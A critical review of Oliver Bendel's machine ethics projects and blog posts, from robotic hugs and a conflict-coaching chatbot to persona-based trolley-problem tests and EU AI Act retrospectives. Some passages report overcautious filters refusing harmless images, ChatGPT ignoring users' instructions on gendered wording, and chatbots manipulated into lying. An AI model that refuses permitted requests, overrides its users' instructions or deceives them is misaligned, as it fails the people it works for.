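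FHNW's project began in March 2020, but there was no robot that year. According to *Increasing Well-being through Robotic Hugs* (Bendel, Puljic and colleagues, 2023), two students were supposed to build and test one, but COVID-19 made tests impossible and they switched to an online survey. Blog readers could not have noticed the change, because the post about the project's start, *The HUGGIE Project*, already presents the survey as the first phase.

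Of the 337 people who opened the survey, 287 completed it. Most had a positive attitude to robots, but only a minority would have accepted a hug from one. The blog reported this result in *Findings on Robotic Hugging*. The headline of a slightly earlier post, *Chocolate Could Increase Acceptance*, was less careful, as it was based on a single participant's remark. The same post states that women want a robot bigger than themselves and men a smaller one. In the paper, these preferences concern hugs with people, and the authors think it likely that they apply to robots too.

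Four other students built HUGGIE in 2022 on a budget of 500 Swiss francs, which was not enough for a real robot of that size. They bought a dressmaker's dummy, padded it, wrapped an electric blanket round its chest and dressed it in a grey hoodie. They pulled its arms with hidden strings. A smartphone under the clothes imitated a heartbeat, a voice from loudspeakers in the head asked for permission to hug, and a cotton pad gave off a scent of coconut. *Hugged by a Robot* describes this setup openly and calls HUGGIE a "hug doll", although the paper's title refers to a robot.

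The students tried HUGGIE on 64 people in a preliminary test and 72 in the main test. In the main test, each person got four hugs from HUGGIE, with different combinations of voice, vibration and scent, and one from a giant teddy bear. About 60 per cent agreed that the hug had calmed them or made them happier, but only about 40 per cent agreed that it had helped them in some way. Just under 70 per cent found it weird. Hardly anyone wanted a HUGGIE at home, and only a slight majority preferred it to the teddy bear.

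Bendel and colleagues conclude that people can benefit from robotic hugs. The participants' answers are encouraging, but they were given straight after the hug, and there was no comparison group without one. The test also could not measure how much warmth contributed, because all four versions of HUGGIE were warm. Block and Kuchenbecker provide better evidence on warmth. They compared hard and cold, soft and cold, and soft and warm versions of their robot and found that warmth made the biggest difference. The evidence for preferring a female voice is even weaker. About three quarters of the participants rejected the idea that a male voice would be better, but HUGGIE had only a female one.

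Three blog posts were about the paper for the AAAI symposium in March 2023. They appeared when the organisers accepted it, before the talk and when the preprint came out. None of them includes the results.

The research also moved away from the customers mentioned in the original announcement. *HUGGIE Project II* (Puljic, Heiz and colleagues, 2022) still lists people's pleasure in buying among the questions that the first project had left open in practice, but none of the eleven parts of the main test's questionnaire was about buying.

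## 2023 to 2026: language models, commentary and looking back

The students who built GOODBOT and MOBO wrote the chatbots' rules by hand. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that instead learns to produce language from very large amounts of text. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known LLM chatbot, in November 2022, and Bendel's projects soon moved to LLMs.

In *Towards Moral Prompt Engineering* (2024), Bendel writes that people often dismissed machine ethics as a curiosity ten years earlier, and that it is now part of everyday business. He presents this change as good news for his field. He mentions guardrails, which limit what a chatbot accepts or says; fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material; and prompt engineering, which steers a finished model through written instructions. All three put rules of conduct into a machine, so they fit his definition of machine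 ethics. But engineers could have developed them without reading any machine ethics, and the post doesn't name a company that learned from the field.

### Miss Tammy

"Moral prompt engineering" is Bendel's term for steering a model's moral conduct through instructions and reference documents. Myriam Rellstab used it in her bachelor's thesis at FHNW between February and August 2024 to build Miss Tammy, a chatbot to help pupils aged 14 to 16 calm their conflicts and talk constructively, especially online. Miss Tammy is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a paying customer can configure without programming. The name plays on "taming". Bendel compares GPT-4o, the underlying model, to a tiger that OpenAI had already tamed and Rellstab was turning into a house cat.

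Bendel suggested using netiquettes, the rules of polite conduct that many websites set for their users. Rellstab visited dozens of Swiss school websites and picked netiquettes that were short, concrete and easy to understand. Miss Tammy had to follow these rules and use them to judge what pupils told it.

*Miss Tammy as a Use Case for Moral Prompt Engineering* (Rellstab and Bendel, 2025) explains how this guidance reaches the model. A field called "Instructions" holds a limited amount of text that applies to every conversation. Rellstab used it to describe the chatbot's task and its roles as coach and mentor. She also wrote 50 instructions, including one to warn of online dangers without causing fear, and listed 29 questions pupils might ask.

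Another field, "Knowledge", takes whole files. Rellstab uploaded the netiquettes and a set of sample dialogues. In one dialogue, a pupil wants to create a hate page about a teacher, and a classmate suggests talking to him instead. When a user writes a message, the system searches the files for relevant passages and adds them to the text the model uses to write its answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it leaves the model unchanged.

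Suppose a pupil writes, "Leo posted a screenshot of our private chat, so I'm going to post one of his." The model is instructed that it is talking to a teenager and should help resolve conflicts. The search finds a school's rule against sharing messages without consent. Miss Tammy might then acknowledge that the pupil is angry, point out that the rule applies to both of them, and suggest asking Leo to delete the post. Plain GPT-4o might give similar advice, but it would not have access to the school's rule.

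Twenty pupils from two classes at a Swiss school tested the chatbots, one group using Miss Tammy and the other standard GPT-4o. Miss Tammy scored 5.38 out of 6 for politeness and appropriateness, against 4.47 for GPT-4o. It gave clearly worded answers 98.33 per cent of the time, against 88.33 per cent for GPT-4o. The two chatbots' answers were about equally long.

The percentages would fit 59 and 53 clear answers out of 60, a difference of only six. The abstract calls Miss Tammy's advantages "significant", but the paper reports no statistical test. It also doesn't specify who gave the ratings. If the pupils did, one group may have been more generous. The research question was about calming conflicts, but politeness and clarity are only indirect signs of that, since a polite answer can fail to calm a quarrel.

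Rellstab and Bendel conclude that the netiquettes were "clearly the essential component" in making the chatbot a moral machine. The test can't show this, because nobody tried the 50 instructions without the netiquettes. In *Encoding Values*, Balaji, Nema and colleagues (2025) used a better design for such a question. They steered language models with sets of ten moral principles, all of similar length, and included a neutral set and a placebo made of random adjectives. The placebo shows whether the content of the principles matters or whether any extra text would change the answers.

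The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. The test group was small, and the same chatbot can answer differently from one conversation to the next. In early 2025 the uploaded files disappeared from many custom GPTs for unknown reasons, and Miss Tammy needed rebuilding, so the version online afterwards differed slightly from the one the pupils had tested. Rellstab and Bendel also worry about the pupils' autonomy, since pupils cannot choose the standards that Miss Tammy applies, as users of the morality menu could. The blog's post about the paper, *Taming the Lion of the LLM*, reports that Miss Tammy did better than GPT-4o but leaves out the scores, the number of pupils and these reservations.

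### The trolley problem, with stereotypes

In spring 2024 Sahan Hatemo gave the open language model Llama-2-13B-chat the trolley problem. According to *An LLM Decides the Trolley Problem*, the model had to decide whether to pull the lever that diverts the tram, answering each time as one of eight personas, including an Italian, a Turk and an Arab. Hatemo collected 30 answers per persona in each cycle, over three consecutive days, which makes 720 answers if each day was one cycle.

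The Western personas were more inclined to pull the lever than the Eastern ones. The Japanese persona repeatedly appealed to *giri*, a sense of duty. The German and Arab personas gave more answers that violated the model's guidelines. According to the post, this is because the training data contains more controversial material about these groups.

The post gives no percentages, so readers cannot judge how large the differences were. Hatemo tested only one model, which is now several generations old. The explanation is a guess because he examined the model's answers, not its training data.

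The wording of a question can also matter more than the persona. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the trolley problem to GPT-4o in several versions. Asked "Should I pull the lever?", it said yes in 14 per cent of cases, and most of its other answers were refusals or evasions. The same question had produced 30 per cent nine days earlier. Asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said yes in 99 per cent of cases. Himmelreich attributes the low figure to safety refusals triggered by the request for advice, not to a moral conviction. Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, likewise found that how researchers present the options distorts the results. Hatemo's testing over three days gives some protection against chance variation, but it would not correct for a misleading question.

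*Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI* (2025), by Hatemo, Weickhardt, Bendel and a fourth author, removed some of these limits. The team tested three small open models with 852 personas, which combined 71 ages, six nationalities and two genders. They added two versions of the dilemma, including one in which stopping the tram requires pushing a large man off a footbridge. They also compared the models' choices with those of people in an online survey.

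The gap was biggest for French personas in the simple lever case. About 90 per cent of French participants would have pulled the lever, but the Chinese model Qwen did so only about 20 per cent of the time. Mistral's model intervened more often than people did for every nationality except the French.

The larger sample makes it clear that the models differ. Their stereotypes are less surprising, because the prompt told each model to take on an identity "with all the typical stereotypes of this persona". The researchers also used six languages for the six nationalities, so a "French" answer may come as much from the French wording as from the French persona. The paper shows that these models can act out national clichés on request, but it is weak evidence that they would treat a French user differently from a German one.

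### Censorship by image generators

Bendel's own comments on generative AI usually start with a small experiment. For *Censorship at DALL-E 3 and Ideogram* (autumn 2023), he asked ChatGPT for a photorealistic picture of two female swimmers competing in the sea. ChatGPT rewrote his request several times and passed the new versions to DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. He got three pictures and an apology for "issues" with a fourth. Bendel suspects that DALL-E 3 rejected ChatGPT's own wording, but ChatGPT could not retrieve that wording when he asked to see it.

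This is weak evidence of censorship, because a technical fault could also explain the missing picture. His other test from the same period makes a fault more plausible. In *The Chinese Whispers Problem*, a similar request for two women racing in a lake produced two people arguing in a pond, at least one of them apparently a bearded man. His example of Ideogram, a rival generator, is stronger evidence. Users could watch a picture take shape until the system flagged it as problematic, stopped and showed a cat instead.

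Bendel (2024) makes the argument more fully in a book chapter, *KI-basierte Textgeneratoren aus Sicht der Ethik* ("AI-based text generators from the perspective of ethics"). He writes that providers apply their own moral rules whether or not the user shares them. Some providers reply that they must do justice to many cultures and individuals with different moral ideas. Bendel answers that users could state in their profile what they want and can tolerate.

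This is close to the morality menu and has the same limit, since it doesn't help third parties, such as someone whose face appears in a fake nude. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a European Commission release that 1848.nl reposted, lists new EU prohibitions, in effect from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent. Bendel's remedy needs a limit because no profile setting could justify those pictures. His complaint about clumsy filters still holds, since the ban doesn't justify refusing a picture of two swimmers in bathing caps.

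### Gender-inclusive German

German traditionally uses masculine plurals such as *Lehrer* ("teachers") for mixed groups. Some writers prefer *Lehrer\*innen* or *Lehrer:innen*, which add the feminine ending after an asterisk or colon. The Rechtschreibrat, the council that sets the official spelling rules, has not adopted these forms.

In *AI Systems Harm the German Language*, from late 2025 or later, Bendel claims that ChatGPT and the translation service DeepL use a "special language" with gendered forms by default, that most German speakers reject it, and that it makes texts imprecise. He cites no survey showing that most speakers reject it and quotes no sentence with a gendered form. His concrete examples are real errors, but they have nothing to do with gender. DeepL once translated "Animal-Computer Interaction" as the German for "Human-Computer Interaction", and ChatGPT tends to write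 *Deep Learning Modelle* without the hyphens that German requires.

An earlier post, *Incorrect Translations of ChatGPT*, adds that ChatGPT often ignores instructions to avoid gendered wording, even from paying customers who have always excluded it. Bendel attributes this to deliberate intervention by OpenAI and accuses the company of siding with people who force this language on others.

Supporters of inclusive wording argue that readers of *Lehrer* tend to picture men, so the traditional form can also be imprecise. Inclusive German need not break spelling rules either, since *Lehrerinnen und Lehrer* and the neutral *Lehrkräfte* are both correct. Bendel does not discuss either point in his posts. His argument about control is stronger, because a tool that ignores an explicit instruction is faulty whatever one thinks of the asterisk, and people who translate into a language they barely know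 cannot spot the problem. This supports a demand for a reliable setting, but it does not show harm to the language as a whole.

### Lies, errors and political agendas

The blog took up LIEBOT again in 2025 because language models also produce falsehoods. In *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines*, Bendel distinguishes models that "hallucinate" from models that somebody has manipulated. A model that hallucinates makes up a fact or a source without anyone having planned it. He does not necessarily count it as a Munchausen machine in the strict sense, because there is no intention behind the falsehood, or at least hardly any way to prove one. A manipulated model comes very close to LIEBOT, which produced falsehoods because its makers intended it to.

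The distinction is useful because it directs attention to the people behind the machine. An invented court case is a reason to improve fact-checking, but if someone has instructed a chatbot to deny a company's accidents, that person should be investigated.

Bendel ends the post by stating that ChatGPT and similar systems "pursue a political agenda and exhibit an ideological tendency". He gives no example, test or source. Researchers could look for a tendency in the answers by asking many political questions in many wordings, but to show an agenda he would need evidence of somebody's aim, such as internal instructions or training guidelines.

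Bendel is more careful in his book chapter. He writes that prejudices and distortions enter AI systems "intentionally or unintentionally", and he traces some cultural bias to training texts that come mostly from the West. A model could therefore favour one side without its makers intending it. His strongest example of what may be deliberate policy is the gendered German, which he attributes to principles at OpenAI without quoting them.

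Even a tendency is hard to measure. Himmelreich warns that studies can mistake refusals for moral positions, and that open questions may produce different answers from questions that force a yes or no. The same problems would affect a political questionnaire. The charge of an agenda remains unproven by the standard that Bendel applies to hallucinations.

### Bendel's view of the risks

The chapter also gives the clearest account of what does and doesn't worry Bendel about generative AI. It covers twelve topics, including copyright, private data in prompts, false information, job losses and growing dependence on tools that write for people. None of them concerns machines escaping human control. He calls the risks considerable but thinks the opportunities are so obvious that people are unlikely to give up the tools. He also counts excessive restriction as a threat and wants business models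 that allow risky and explicit content.

He is also unconvinced by talk of conscious machines. *Alter3 in Venice* describes a humanoid robot in an installation at the 2025 Architecture Biennale. The installation is about whether AI could develop a form of self-awareness, and draws on Douglas Hofstadter's idea that consciousness arises when a system reflects on itself. Bendel responds in one sentence that GPT-4, GPT-5 and other language models cannot create such a thing. He may well be right, but the post contains no argument against Hofstadter.

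### Looking back

In *A Look Back at GOODBOT*, Bendel recalls that in 2013 he had discussed connecting a chatbot to an automatic emergency call to the police. He now considers this risky and perhaps impractical with millions of users. He writes that offering support and then giving an emergency number "still seem to be effective". GOODBOT provides no evidence for this, since it was hardly used outside the laboratory.

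The question is still a practical one for Bendel. *A Virtual Buddy for Inmates* introduces a chatbot for Lenzburg Prison in Switzerland, a project he is responsible for that began in March 2026. The chatbot will run offline on two or three tablets at first and later on 30, and is supposed to reduce loneliness. The post doesn't mention what the chatbot will do if a prisoner writes about suicide. GOODBOT's last step was to give an emergency number, which is of limited use to someone locked in a cell. The prison chatbot would need a different last step, such as alerting the staff, which would raise questions of privacy.

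Other retrospectives compare Bendel's early work with a recent product or law. *The Morality Menu as a Model for Siri?* responds to sliders that Apple introduced in summer 2026 for the pace and expressiveness of Siri's voice. Bendel's 2018 sketch of a menu for voice assistants already had a slider for making the voice more human or more machine-like. The two designs are similar, but sliders are a common way to adjust a voice, and the post gives no evidence that Apple knew of his sketch.

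His claim to have influenced the engineers' association IEEE is better founded. According to *IEEE Honors Pioneering Work in AI Ethics*, he criticised drafts of its guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design*, for considering only humans, and asked for animals' interests to be included. IEEE took up the suggestion in 2017 and listed him among the contributors to one committee in the 2019 edition. In 2026 it gave him a digital badge. This record shows that he took part and, if the post is accurate, that he changed the text. The post doesn't quote the changed passage or say whether others had asked for the same thing. Nor does it say what became of his other points, including his call for more recognition of machine ethics and his doubts about including religious perspectives.

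The claim about EU law is weaker. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. *From Machine Ethics to EU Law* (before August 2026) and *A Decade Before Article 50* (after August 2026) both compare this duty with a talk Bendel gave at a European Parliament event in Brussels on 8 September 2016. There he presented GOODBOT, which kept reminding users that it was only a machine. In November 2017 he asked an online audience at another conference whether a care robot should do the same.

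The later post says that the Parliament sought his advice "on this very topic". But his talk was called "Moral and Immoral Machines", and the event was about the merging of humans and machines in general. Neither post cites a draft, report or politician that took the idea from him. The rule could also have come from other sources, such as Google Duplex's practice of introducing itself as a robot. The posts show that Bendel raised the issue before the law existed, but not that he influenced it.

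They have the date right. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), a law firm's overview, confirms that most of Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, although an amendment postponed certain duties. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet one of these, the separate requirement to mark AI-generated content.

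GOODBOT's reminders also went further than the law, since Article 50 requires no notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person that they are dealing with an AI.
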